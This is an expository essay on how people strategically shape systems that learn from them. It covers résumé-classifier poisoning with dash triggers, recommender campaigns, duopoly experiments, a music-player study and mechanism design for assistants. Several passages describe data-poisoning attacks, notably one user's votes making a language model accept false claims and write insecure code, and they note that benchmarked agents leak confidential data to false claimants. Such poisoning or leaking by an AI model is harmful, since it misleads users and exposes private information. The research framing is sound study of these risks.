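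Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. A language model learned to tag each résumé with up to ten computing skills. The simulated collective inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words of a résumé and changed its label to a chosen skill. Changing fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to make the model reliably assign that skill to any résumé with the dashes.

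People often can't change their own labels. When the collective could only add dashes to résumés that already had the chosen skill, it had to change about 10% of those résumés, or 1% to 5% of all résumés. The model then included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. In both versions, the collective had more influence when the developers trained the model for longer, because a well-trained model picks up rare patterns.

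These groups are also hard to deter. A freelancer, for example, loses nothing by adding the dashes, so a collegial mechanism would not protect against this.

Getting people to join may be the harder part. Suppose membership lowers a person's payoff by c, a collective of size α gives each member a payoff equal to its success rate S(α), and non-members still get a share f of that. Joining is worthwhile only if S(α) > c/(1 − f). With c = 0.1 and f = 0.5, nobody else wants to join until the success rate passes 20%, and then everybody does. With f = 0.95, the threshold is 2, which no success rate can reach. Freelancers who don't add the dashes get nothing from them, so f is low. But if video makers trained a platform to ignore video length, everybody with long videos would benefit, so few would have a reason to help.

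Collectives can also reduce each other's success. In experiments for *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), the success rate of a collective that almost always succeeded alone sometimes fell to about 25% when another was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) bounds each collective's success in terms of the collectives' sizes and how well their goals align. A collective can calculate its own bound with only partial knowledge of the others.

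### Changing other people's recommendations

Some people shape an assistant for the benefit of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* reports that 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. For example, users have organised campaigns to promote creators whose work they believe a platform suppresses.

In the paper's model, the platform records how much each user likes each item and looks for patterns of taste that many users share. It measures the strength of each pattern by its singular value and discards those below a threshold. If a small group's unusual tastes fall below the threshold, the platform recommends popular items to that group.

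Suppose 100 users rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while four users do the opposite. The strength of each rating pattern is the square root of its number of users, here 10 and 2. A platform that discards patterns with a strength below 3 recommends the popular book to all 104 users. If 20 of the majority instead rate the niche book 0.6 to support it, the weaker pattern's strength rises to 3.1 and the platform keeps that pattern. The four niche readers then get the book they want, and the 20 supporters still get the popular book because they rated it higher.

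If supporters rate the niche book 0.5, the pattern stays below the threshold, and if they rate it above 1, they get the niche book themselves. The paper provides an algorithm for finding a suitable rating, but to use it, the group must know or estimate several facts about everybody's tastes and the platform's threshold. The algorithm's guarantee also relies on conditions that are stricter than necessary, and this small example does not meet them.

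The platform gains too, even if its users intend the campaign as a protest. Its recommendations suit more people, and the supporters' extra ratings count as engagement, which the platform can use to sell advertising.

The same paper tests the idea on data from Goodreads, a website where readers record and review books. The researchers trained a language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015. They then altered the data as if 80% of the users who mainly read the 30 most popular books had added niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, and the test does not show how well a smaller campaign would work.

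### Learning from data the assistant has changed

Developers often test a model on some people before releasing it to everyone. If the model changes how the test group behaves, the test may not show how accurate the model will be for others. Rodemann and colleagues give the example of a company that tests a route-planning app in San Francisco before releasing it across the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the test behave more as the app predicts, which makes it look accurate, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite.

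Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the app's error can be even then. The limits depend on how many drivers were in the test and what share of them changed their route because of the app. The researchers assume that people's behaviour changes continuously with the model, but not that people are rational or follow any particular strategy. The guarantee is weaker when a larger share of drivers react, so influencing people more reduces what a company can learn from them.

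They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. An employment service might use a model to predict who will be out of work for a long time, and offer those people training. If the training works, they find jobs sooner and the predictions become less accurate. The more people the service trains, the weaker the guarantee about how the model will perform elsewhere, though retraining on the altered data can sometimes strengthen it.

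An assistant can't learn from these limits what people would have done without its influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method that can help, which is to record each prediction alongside the outcome and treat the prediction as one possible cause of that outcome. It works only if the predictions vary in a suitable way. If a news app has settled on a 20-minute daily queue and people read for 20 minutes, the data don't show whether the queue influences them. If the app queues 16 minutes for a randomly chosen group and they read for 18, the data show that each minute in the queue adds half a minute of reading, and that people would read for 10 minutes with no queue.

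The experiment would not identify the tenth of users who deliberately read five minutes more. They would raise the average for the group with 16 minutes in the queue to 18.5 minutes. The app would still measure the effect of its queue correctly, but it would estimate that people read 10.5 minutes without one. It would get the same estimate if all users had come to like the news slightly more.

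## Evidence that people shape systems that learn from them

A platform's records don't show whether people chose something because they liked it or because they wanted to influence what the system learned. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence of shaping by writing the learning program themselves and observing how people play against it, or by keeping the program fixed and changing what people believe about it.

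### People against five learning programs

In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), people ran one of two competing firms for 40 rounds while a computer program ran the other. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. In equilibrium, each firm would produce 36 units and earn 1,296 a round. A player who always produced 54 would earn 1,458 a round once the program had learned to respond with 27, while the program would earn 729.

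The players knew that the program followed a fixed rule, but not which one. There were five:

- The best-response program chose the output that would have earned it the most against the player's last output.
- The fictitious-play program did the same against the player's whole record so far.
- The trial-and-error program changed its output by four units at a time. It kept going in the same direction if its profit rose and turned round if its profit fell.
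- The reinforcement-learning program picked outputs at random, but favoured those close to ones that had already earned it a lot.
- The imitation program copied whichever firm had earned more in the last round.

Altogether 681 people took part, 50 of them in a laboratory in Bonn and the rest online. Repeat attempts added another 580 games. The laboratory players were paid according to their profits, about €10 on average, while the online players competed only for a place on a high-score table.

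As in the earlier duopoly, a player who steadily produces 54 against the best-response program makes up her early loss within a few rounds.

The researchers counted how many people did something like this, defined as producing at least 50 units in at least 36 of the 40 rounds. The average outputs below come from the main online version.

| Program | Players' average output | Program's average output | High output throughout, first attempt | High output throughout, repeat attempts |
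|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | 19% | 32% |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | 14% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.5 | 35.7 | 15% | 14% |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | 13% | 11% |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | 15% | 11% |

About 15% of first-time players kept their output high throughout. This alone is weak evidence of teaching, because the share was just as large against the imitation program, where the tactic fails. Repeat attempts provide stronger evidence, since the share rose to about a third against the best-response program and fell against the imitation program. Self-selection may explain some of the rise, because returning online players could choose to face the same program again, and those who had found a winning tactic had more reason to do so.

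Stronger evidence comes from a comparison with a simulated player that always knew the program's next move and chose the most profitable reply, but ignored how that reply would affect later rounds. On repeat attempts, people earned more on average than the simulated player against the best-response, reinforcement-learning and trial-and-error programs. They couldn't have predicted the next move any better, so they must have gained by influencing the program's later moves.

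One player found the kind of cycle that Schipper mentions in his work on strategic teaching. Against the best-response program, this player repeatedly produced about 108, 70, 54 and then 42 units. The cycle earns an average of 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for always producing 54 and 1,522 for the best possible cycle. The player commented "tried to trick him" on one game and "tricked him" on another.

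Most players did less well. Against the best-response, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs, first-time players earned slightly less on average than the equilibrium profit of 1,296. They beat the programs mainly because their high output reduced the programs' profits more than their own. On repeat attempts, players averaged more than 1,296 against the best-response and fictitious-play programs. The highest scores came against the reinforcement-learning program, which nine of the top ten players faced, but luck contributed a lot to these scores. In the best game, the program happened to settle on producing about 10 units, which left most of the market to the player.

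### Why the imitation program held out

The imitation program was the only one that earned more than its human opponents. Suppose it is producing 36 units when a player raises her output to 54. The price falls to 19, so she earns 972 and the program earns 648. The other programs would tend to cut their output. The imitation program copies her because she earned more, and when both produce 54, both profits fall to zero. If she then cuts her output to 27, she earns 729 while the program earns 1,458, so it keeps producing the 54 units it copied from her.

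As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more, and the program never copies a smaller output. A player who understands this does best to keep her output below the program's. For example, if the program starts at 40, she can produce 34 and earn 1,156 a round. Even the best players never reached the equilibrium profit, although a programming error made the program drift slightly towards lower outputs, which should have helped them. Some people learned from experience. The share who started with at most 30 units in each of the first five rounds rose from 1% on first attempts to 16% on repeat attempts.

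This resistance had a drawback, because the imitation program's own profits also fell as the game went on. The fictitious-play program yielded to its opponents but earned the most of the five, at over 1,000 a round. An assistant also could not easily use the imitation rule, because the rule compares the program's profit with a rival's, and an assistant is supposed to raise its principal's payoff, not to finish ahead of her.

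### Do people treat programs differently?

People seem more willing to compete aggressively against a program than against another person. In an earlier experiment with a similar duopoly, people playing each other produced about 9% less than the equilibrium output. Against the programs, they produced over 33% more than equilibrium, or over 17% more in the laboratory. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment had fewer rounds and a slightly different price formula. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people may care about being fair to other people, fear their retaliation or expect them to be harder to fool.

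Players were less aggressive when their pay depended on their profits. Laboratory players paid this way produced 42.3 units on average, compared with 48.7 online. Two more laboratory groups produced almost as much as the online players, 47.7 units when paid a fixed €10 and 48.5 when unpaid. The difference therefore came from paying people by results and not from the location. Since most of the players were unpaid, the experiment probably overstates how aggressively people would play if they had something to lose.

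The experiment shows that ordinary people can work out how to steer a learning program within 40 rounds, without knowing the rule it follows. But they were playing against the program and had no reason to care about its losses. The programs also had fixed goals of their own and did not infer what the players wanted. A principal has less reason to exploit an assistant designed to help her, so the results are more relevant where an assistant serves several people or works partly for a company.

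### A music player with random songs

In a 2024 experiment, Cen and colleagues built a music player to test whether people would shape a system that learned their tastes. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants listened for two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump to another part of it.

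The player chose songs at random whatever the participants did, so only the instructions differed between groups. There were two sets of instructions, which the researchers assigned independently:

- The incentive condition came at the start. Half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. The others read that the study was about what people in general like.
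- The information condition came before the second session. One group read that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to listening time. A third group read nothing about how it learned.

Neither message should affect a naive listener, but both changed what people did. Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered used them for 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told that listening time mattered. (The paper's summary gives a ratio of 1.9, but these averages give about 1.8.) The group given no information fell about halfway between, so people probably already assumed that the algorithm used likes to some extent.

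Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, clicked the other controls 6.9 more times and spent less time on each song. They may have given up some enjoyment to sample and rate more music. Expecting recommendations had a larger effect on people who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week. It led them to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for less frequent users, perhaps because frequent listeners care more about good recommendations.

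The experiment counted how many songs people rated but couldn't check the ratings against their true tastes, so it doesn't show whether people misled the algorithm. Pressing "like" gives a listener no immediate benefit, so a naive listener might never do it. Someone who presses it after every song she enjoys is shaping what the algorithm learns, but honestly.

### Were participants just doing what the researchers wanted?

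People in experiments sometimes guess what the researchers hope to see and act accordingly, which psychologists call experimenter demand. A participant who reads that an algorithm uses likes may take this as a request to click the like button. Cen and colleagues offer three arguments against this explanation, some more convincing than others.

The researchers' best argument against demand effects comes from the incentive condition. Each participant saw only one version of it, so they could not tell what the researchers were comparing, and neither version specified which behaviour the algorithm tracked. People who expected recommendations still used likes, skips and other controls more, even in the group that received no information about the algorithm. Demand effects are a poor explanation for that. However, the two versions differed in more than whether recommendations would follow. One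 described a test of an algorithm that would try to learn the participant's preferences, which might have made people more attentive or encouraged them to help the algorithm.

Cen and colleagues also argue that the information changed behaviour that the instructions didn't mention. For example, people who read about listening time used likes less often. This fits shaping, but it also fits obedience, because someone trying to follow an instruction about listening time might neglect the buttons. They also report that people who read about likes significantly changed how much their listening time varied between songs, but the effect had a p-value of 0.06, which misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

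The last argument is that younger and older people responded differently. When they expected recommendations, participants under 35 made 5.6 more quick skips, while older participants made 1.3 more. Cen and colleagues doubt that demand would produce this difference, because the instructions had nothing to do with age. But younger and older people might also differ in how they try to please a researcher. The increase in the number of songs rated did not differ significantly between the age groups.

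In Cen and colleagues' study, people who expected no recommendations seemed to respond to information about how the algorithm works about as strongly as everyone else. This fits poorly with the theory that people shape an algorithm to get better recommendations, because the information should then matter most to those who expect them. People who expected nothing in return may have acted out of habit, as the researchers suggest, or they may have wanted to give the study accurate data. Some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. The incentive condition therefore provides better evidence of shaping than the difference in the use of likes, even though that difference is larger.

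Ten minutes with a music player also differs greatly from years with an assistant. The researchers told people how the algorithm learned, whereas users of real platforms have to work this out from experience and may get it wrong. People's behavior didn't affect which songs they heard, so the experiment can't show whether shaping would have brought them better music or whether they would have continued doing it. Because the experiment compares group averages, it doesn't show how many people engaged in shaping.

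### What people say they do

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it on the platforms they normally used. They had ChatGPT sort the written answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47% as definitely describing strategic behaviour, 28% as describing none and 25% as unclear.

The 47% is a rough figure. The question gave two examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember or exaggerate their own. They had also just spent ten minutes with an algorithm that was supposedly learning from them. ChatGPT's classifications also seem to have varied widely, as the paper reports a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

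The answers themselves are more useful, because they describe behaviour that the music player couldn't detect. Two participants had rated a Blink-182 song during the experiment as though they liked it, because they wanted more rock or punk, though one of them hated the song. Both misled the algorithm about one song to show it what kind of music they wanted. Another participant tried to be unpredictable on YouTube by liking videos they disliked and disliking ones they enjoyed, so that the site wouldn't keep showing them the same things. They used their subscriptions to find what they wanted. Another searched for products on Google so that advertisements for those products would appear elsewhere.

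These habits could mislead a company testing a new algorithm. If users press "like" more often, the company may conclude that they prefer the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that users might instead be less satisfied with them and be pressing the button to change what the algorithm recommends.

Designers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as clicking "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping, which they treat as natural behaviour. Based on 34 interviews, Li and colleagues divided implicit feedback into intentional and unintentional types. It is intentional when people watch or skip something expecting the algorithm to use it as a signal. People gave unintentional feedback mostly when they were simply consuming content. They used explicit feedback mainly to customise their feeds, for instance to remove inappropriate content.

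The interviewees were all active users of platforms that depend heavily on algorithms, so the study can't show how common these habits are in general. Many respondents to the small surveys by Haupt and colleagues and in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* also reported influencing their own or other people's feeds. All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may forget to mention habits they are barely aware of, or describe as strategy something they did for other reasons.

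### The case that users rarely behave strategically

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a 2023 position paper by three researchers at Google, predicts by contrast that strategic behaviour by users will be relatively limited, if it exists at all, and that content creators will have more reason to think strategically. According to the paper, users have limited time and attention and are unlikely to reason about how other users, creators or the system will respond to them.

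Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The paper describes a listener who picks a track she doesn't especially like because she expects the service to follow it with better ones by the same artist. It counts this as ordinary planning if she thinks the service follows a fixed policy or is trying to serve her. It would call her strategic if she believed the service was promoting certain music regardless of her interests and she acted to stop it. She is shaping the system in both cases. Most of the behaviour that Cen and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe would count as planning under this definition.

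The remaining disagreement is about how far ahead people think, and the paper may be largely right on this point. Pressing "like" more often takes almost no effort and requires no theory of how other users behave. In the duopoly, only about 15% of first-time players kept their output high throughout, even though they had a clear score to maximise and nothing else to do. One participant out of hundreds stood out for finding an almost perfect cycle. Simple shaping seems common when it is easy, while the elaborate kind that many theorems allow for is probably rare. The paper has no data on how often users try to influence their recommendations, so it gives little reason to doubt that simple shaping is common.

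It also suggests that people would have less reason to manipulate a recommender that let them state their preferences and explained its choices. The duopoly and the music player don't test this, since neither allowed conversation. This matters for language-model assistants because people can tell them what they want. A user who trusts the assistant to act on her words has less need to send signals through her behaviour. But when principals have conflicting interests, talking to the assistant also gives them another way to mislead it.

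### When one system learns from many people

The best-known case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that pranksters got to post offensive messages. Fickinger and colleagues use it as an example of exaggerated demonstrations. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day and blamed a coordinated attack. The episode shows that a hostile group can quickly embarrass a company, but it is weaker evidence that people can shape what a system learns, because some of the offensive messages only repeated what users had told Tay to say. The pranksters were also hardly principals in the usual sense, since they wanted to cause a scandal and didn't need a useful chatbot.

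Modern language models mostly learn from users more slowly, when developers retrain them on collected feedback. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user with no special access could change a model for everybody by writing prompts and voting on the responses. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, small by current standards. In the main experiments, they trained a model on 2,000 rated responses, 10% from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary feedback dataset.

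One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In two-option questions, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterwards, depending on the version. The lower figure is about what random guessing would produce, so that version mostly removed the model's ability to recognise the claim as false. With false financial news, the model chose the attacker's version 81% of the time, up from 34%. Its scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in either case, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the change.

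The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the main set-up, the model gave its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers contained the false claim. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of the model's solutions to open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than contradict what it knows.

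More feedback from other people gave little protection. In the financial news test, 100 tainted examples still produced a success rate of 73% when the researchers mixed them with 10,000 ordinary ones. The result depended mainly on the number of tainted examples, not their share. A large user base might therefore dilute an attack less than developers expect, although commercial systems may learn from far more feedback than the researchers tested.

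A single vote can't express how strongly somebody feels, so this attacker gained influence by voting repeatedly, whereas the labellers in the model by Kleine Buening and colleagues did so by exaggerating. Limiting how many votes count from each account would make this attack harder, unless the attacker opened more accounts. The researchers simulated the feedback and didn't test any commercial service, which might filter feedback before training. They repeated the experiment with a second training method and call the effects comparable, but the reported figures are far lower, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers.

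The experiment shows what a determined user could do to a model that learns from unfiltered votes, but it does not measure how many users would want to do this. A principal who sincerely wanted a shared assistant to suit her could vote in the same way, but she would have to use the resulting assistant, and she would probably not cast hundreds of votes.

### Following rules for several users

Some assistants serve several people at once without learning from their votes. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on three tasks of this kind:

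- In the first, people of different rank give the assistant conflicting instructions. A chief executive might order a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it, and the assistant has to decide which instructions to follow.
- In the second, the assistant guards confidential information such as salaries. It has to answer people who have permission and refuse those who don't, including some who falsely claim to be authorised.
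- In the third, it arranges a meeting for people who may not reveal all their constraints at once, so it has to ask for what is missing.

Even leading models often failed to keep consistent priorities when users disagreed. They also leaked more private information as conversations went on, and were slow to collect the information they needed to schedule a meeting. This may be partly because developers train models mainly on conversations with one person. The interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had no separate roles for different users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into a single user turn and label each with its author.

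The benchmark tests whether models comply with stated rules. Yang and colleagues describe the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' payoffs, but they set the weights and payoffs in advance. In the first task, for example, the assistant receives each person's rank, and in the third everybody has equal weight. The assistant never has to infer how much each person cares about something, which would give people a reason to exaggerate. They leave that problem to later work.

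In the second task, some people lie to the assistant, but about their authority, not their preferences. Another language model played the users in the second and third tasks, so the results don't show how real colleagues would behave. They do suggest that shared assistants have more basic problems to solve first. A model that loses track of who said what can't reliably weigh their preferences, even if everyone is honest.

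Yang and colleagues also worry that, without a clear rule for settling conflicts, a model may side with whoever sounds most assertive or speaks most often. If so, people who noticed would have a reason to repeat themselves and overstate their case. Testing whether they do would require an assistant that serves the same people long enough for them to notice what works.

### Assistants that remember

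Memory gives people more reason to shape an assistant, because a single action can affect how it treats them for months. It also creates a new source of error when people other than the owner speak to the assistant. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one person but came to involve others, in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. Such an assistant may treat somebody else's words as its owner's. If a guest asks a shared speaker for decaffeinated coffee, it may remember this as the owner's preference.

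People already try to keep recommendation platforms from learning the wrong preferences. Some participants in the music-player experiment said they kept separate accounts or used private browsing so that a link from a friend wouldn't affect their recommendations. One was often scared to let a friend with different tastes search for music on their phone. These people withhold misleading evidence, which makes the system's model of their preferences more accurate.

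Direct evidence about how people steer assistants with long memories is still scarce. The review by Chen and colleagues covers 58 studies, each of which had to describe a risk that arises when other people become involved. It was not designed to find owners who deliberately manage what their own assistant believes. Users could do this with Promptile, a tool that stores fragments of past prompts. Somebody who knew that the tool ranks her rewritten fragments higher could rewrite a fragment more often than she needed to, though this doesn't show that people would.

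Experiments with simpler systems make it hard to predict whether people will change their behavior to influence a learning assistant. People who expected a single set of song recommendations changed how they listened, and they could gain more by influencing an assistant that remembers them for years. But they can also tell such an assistant what they want, and many products let them read and delete what it has stored. People who can correct a false memory directly have little need to spend weeks changing their behavior to correct it.

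Researchers could adapt the incentive condition from the music-player experiment to find out. They could tell a random half of an assistant's users that it will remember the next few conversations, tell the other half that it will forget them, and compare how the two groups behave. To see whether people mislead the assistant or only inform it better, they would also need a measure of what people want that doesn't depend on what the assistant sees, such as a private choice. The study would have to run for months, because people may try to steer a new assistant and then stop once it serves them well enough.

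## Making honest behaviour worthwhile while the assistant keeps updating

A rule that makes honesty worthwhile in a single round may stop doing so when the assistant keeps reusing what it learned. Economists have long studied this problem in auctions and contracts, and some of their designs could work for assistants.

### Honest in one round, dishonest over many

A mechanism is dynamically incentive compatible if honest behaviour is best for each principal after every history, counting all future uses of what the assistant learns. Let h be everything a principal has seen so far, and V(h) the most she can expect to gain from then on. If she reports r, she gets v(r) from what the assistant does and makes a payment p(r), which may be zero. Then

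V(h) = max E[v(r) − p(r) + δV(h′)],

where the maximum is over all the reports she could make, h′ is the history after this round and δ is the weight she gives the next round. The mechanism is dynamically incentive compatible if an honest report reaches this maximum for every principal and every h. That includes histories in which she has already lied, so an exaggeration last month gives her no reason to continue.

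*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) distinguishes two versions of incentive compatibility. Interim incentive compatibility means that honesty is a principal's best choice on average over what the other principals might currently want, provided they are honest too. Periodic ex post incentive compatibility means that honesty is her best choice whatever they currently want, though she may later learn something that makes her wish she had answered differently.

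A rule can make honesty the best strategy in each round taken alone and still fail this test. Suppose an assistant auctions a team's only parking space every morning, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In a single auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, because a person's bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Maya values the space at 10 and her only rival bids 4. She bids 10, pays 4 and gains 6.

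Now suppose the assistant sets a minimum price of 80% of the previous day's highest bid to raise more money. After Maya's honest bid on Monday, Tuesday's minimum is 8 and she gains only 2, for a total of 8 over the two days. If she had bid 5 on Monday, she would still have won at a price of 4, Tuesday's minimum would have been 4, and she would have gained 12 in total. A minimum price fixed in advance gives nobody a reason to lie. Maya has a reason to bid low only because the assistant uses her bid to set the next day's minimum, which is another form of the ratchet effect.

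### Commitment and the revelation principle

The team could solve Maya's problem by promising that no bid will ever affect a later price. The revelation principle relies on promises like this. Under the principle, if people reach an outcome by playing a game strategically, a designer can reach the same outcome by asking for their preferences and giving them no reason to lie. The designer builds people's strategies into the rule, as the median rule with fixed votes did for the shared thermostat. Bergemann and Välimäki (2017), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, trace the many-round version to Myerson's 1986 work.

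The principle assumes that the designer can commit to using the answers only as promised. That commitment is hard to make when the assistant's developer may retrain it next year on everything it has stored. Deleting the bids after each auction would make the promise easier to believe, but the assistant would then learn nothing from them.

The revelation principle also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium, and there may be others. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two people each report a 0 or a 1. Both are content if they both tell the truth or both lie, but each loses 1 if only one of them lies, so neither has a reason to stop lying while the other lies. Adding a third possible message can remove the lying equilibrium, whereas no rule that only asks for a 0 or a 1 can do so and still give the designer her best outcome.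 Whitmeyer proves that a designer can safely limit herself to honest rules in every setting only if she assumes that people will play her favourite equilibrium. If people's preferences are private and independent, and money adds to everybody's payoff in the same simple way, the designer can adjust payments so that honesty is the only equilibrium, at almost no loss to herself.

### When the best rule encourages disguise

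The revelation principle can fail when misleading behaviour costs something. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, extends work published with Vincent Conitzer in 2016 and gives a simple example. Beth is deciding whether to buy a crate of produce from Pam, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. She wants it unless it is rotten, but can judge it only by its appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. She can use dyes and scents to make decent produce look fresh or rotten produce look decent, each at a cost of 10, or to make rotten produce look fresh at a cost of 30.

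If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam disguises rotten produce as decent and still gains 10. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, Pam spends 10 on making decent produce look fresh but would lose money doing the same with rotten produce, so Beth gets exactly the crates she wants. Beth can't achieve this with a rule that leaves Pam content to show every crate as it is. Such a rule would have to accept crates that look decent, and Pam could then profit by disguising rotten produce as decent.

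Kephart and Conitzer (2021) work out when the revelation principle holds, meaning that a designer can still consider only honest rules. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) studies settings where some people can't pass for some others. It proves that when the principle fails there, finding the best rule is NP-hard even with only two possible outcomes, so no efficient method exists unless a standard conjecture is false.

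The result matters for assistants that learn from demonstrations, which people often can't fake without giving something up. The music service with the concert tickets worked like Beth's stricter rule, since it identified jazz fans only by making them exaggerate. So dynamic incentive compatibility may make any one decision worse. But it has a separate advantage when an assistant keeps its data. Beth's records would show that Pam never sells decent produce, and anyone who later used them without knowing Beth's rule would draw the wrong conclusion.

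### Paying for harm to others

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without relying on the effort or loss that the behaviour itself involves. Suppose an assistant chooses between options A and B for three principals with the following payoffs.

| | First principal | Second principal | Third principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Option B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Payment when B wins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

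The assistant chooses B, which has the higher total. Each principal then pays for the harm her presence does to the others. Without the second principal, A would have won by 5 to 4, and the other two would have had a total of 5 instead of 4, so the second principal pays 1. Without the third, A would have won by 5 to 3, so the third pays 2. The first principal pays nothing because her presence didn't change the outcome.

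Nobody can gain by lying. The first principal could force A by claiming it is worth more than 7 to her, but she would then pay 7, the amount the others lost, for something worth 5 to her. The second would still pay 1 if she exaggerated. If she claimed that B was worth less than 1 to her, A would win and she would lose the 2 she gains by being honest. Economists call this the pivot mechanism because only people whose reports change the decision pay. It belongs to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves family.

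The mechanism is vulnerable to principals who lie together. Suppose B is really worth 1 to each of the second and third principals, so A should win by 5 to 2. If both claim 6, B wins by 12 to 5. B would still win if either one of their claims were removed, so neither pays anything.

The payments also have to leave the group. If the assistant divided them among the three, each person would have a reason to influence how much the others paid. A firm could charge its departments' budgets and keep the money, but a household would have to give it away. In a public service, the main objection is that payments measure preferences in money, so the assistant would treat a rich resident's mild wish as equal to a poor resident's urgent need.

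### Payments over many rounds

When decisions are linked over time, a person can harm others by delaying them or by using up something they will need. Bergemann and Välimäki's dynamic pivot mechanism extends the payments to cover this. In each round, everybody reports what they currently know about their preferences, and the assistant chooses the action that starts the best plan for the group as a whole. Each person pays

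what the others lose today + δ × what the others lose from tomorrow onwards,

where both losses compare the actual decision with the one the assistant would have made without her.

In one of their examples, several people need a facility that can handle one task at a time. Suppose three researchers share a computer, their jobs are worth 10, 6 and 4, and each day's delay reduces a job's value by 10%. The assistant runs the most valuable job first. This delays the other two jobs by a day, which lowers the second job's value from 6 to 5.4 and the third's from 3.6 to 3.24, so the owner of the first job pays the total loss of 0.96. If the computer had been available for only one day, she would have paid 6, because the second job would not have run at all.

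When the second job runs, its owner pays 0.4 for delaying the last one. If she is honest, her payoff, valued on the first day, is 0.9 × (6 − 0.4) = 5.04. If she pretended that her job was worth 11, it would run first, but she would pay 1.36 for delaying both of the others, leaving her with 4.64.

Honesty is best in general because of how the payments add up. From any point onwards, a person's payoff minus her payments equals the group's total payoff minus what the others could have had without her. She can't influence the second amount, so she does best when the group's total is as large as possible, which an honest report lets the assistant achieve.

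The mechanism also requires little commitment from the assistant, which only has to honour the current round's payments. A plan that is best for the group today will still be best tomorrow, so the assistant has no reason to break it. Maya's problem arose because the assistant was trying to raise money. If it had maximised the team's welfare instead, it would have charged her 4 again on Tuesday.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Each person's payoff depends only on her own information and the decision. One person's information reveals nothing about another's. Everyone values payoffs in money on the same scale and discounts the future at the same rate. Finally, everyone knows how preferences are likely to change, including how the assistant's decisions affect them. In their later survey, Bergemann and Välimäki add that honesty is generally no longer a dominant strategy over many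 rounds, so the guarantee also requires the others to be honest.

The payments can look strange. In an example adapted from that survey, a team has one conference ticket, which is worth 0.5 to Ana. It is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing to Ben, who will find out which tomorrow, and waiting a day reduces its value by 10%. Giving the ticket to either of them today has an expected value of 0.5, while waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the assistant waits. Ana and Ben must each pay 0.05 today for delaying the other, who could otherwise have had the ticket at once. Two departments might accept such a charge, but housemates would probably find it absurd to pay for a day on which nothing happened.

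### Keeping the money in the group

Athey and Segal's team mechanism, published in 2013, starts by paying each principal the total payoff of all the others. Her own payoff plus the payment then equals the payoff of the whole group, so she wants the best decision for the group. In the choice between A and B, the first principal would receive 7, the second 4 and the third 3. Each would end up with 7, but somebody would have to provide the 14 in payments for a decision worth 7 to the group.

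The balanced version removes this subsidy. Whenever a person reports something new, she pays another member of the group the amount by which her report lowers the others' expected welfare, or receives from that member the amount by which it raises it. Suppose Ben reports each evening whether he needs the household's car, and he is equally likely to need it or not. The others can expect a payoff of 4 if he needs it and 8 if he doesn't, so they expect 6 before he reports. He pays a housemate 2 when he asks for the car and receives 2 when he doesn't. Asking therefore costs him 4 compared with not asking, which is exactly what the others lose. The payments average zero, so the housemate neither gains nor loses from them over time, and the housemate cannot influence them.

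The survey explains why the payment has to depend on the change in expectations. A simpler scheme, which bases payments on an average over what the others might report, works in a single round. But over many rounds, people learn some of those reports before making their own, and the payments can then give them a reason to lie.

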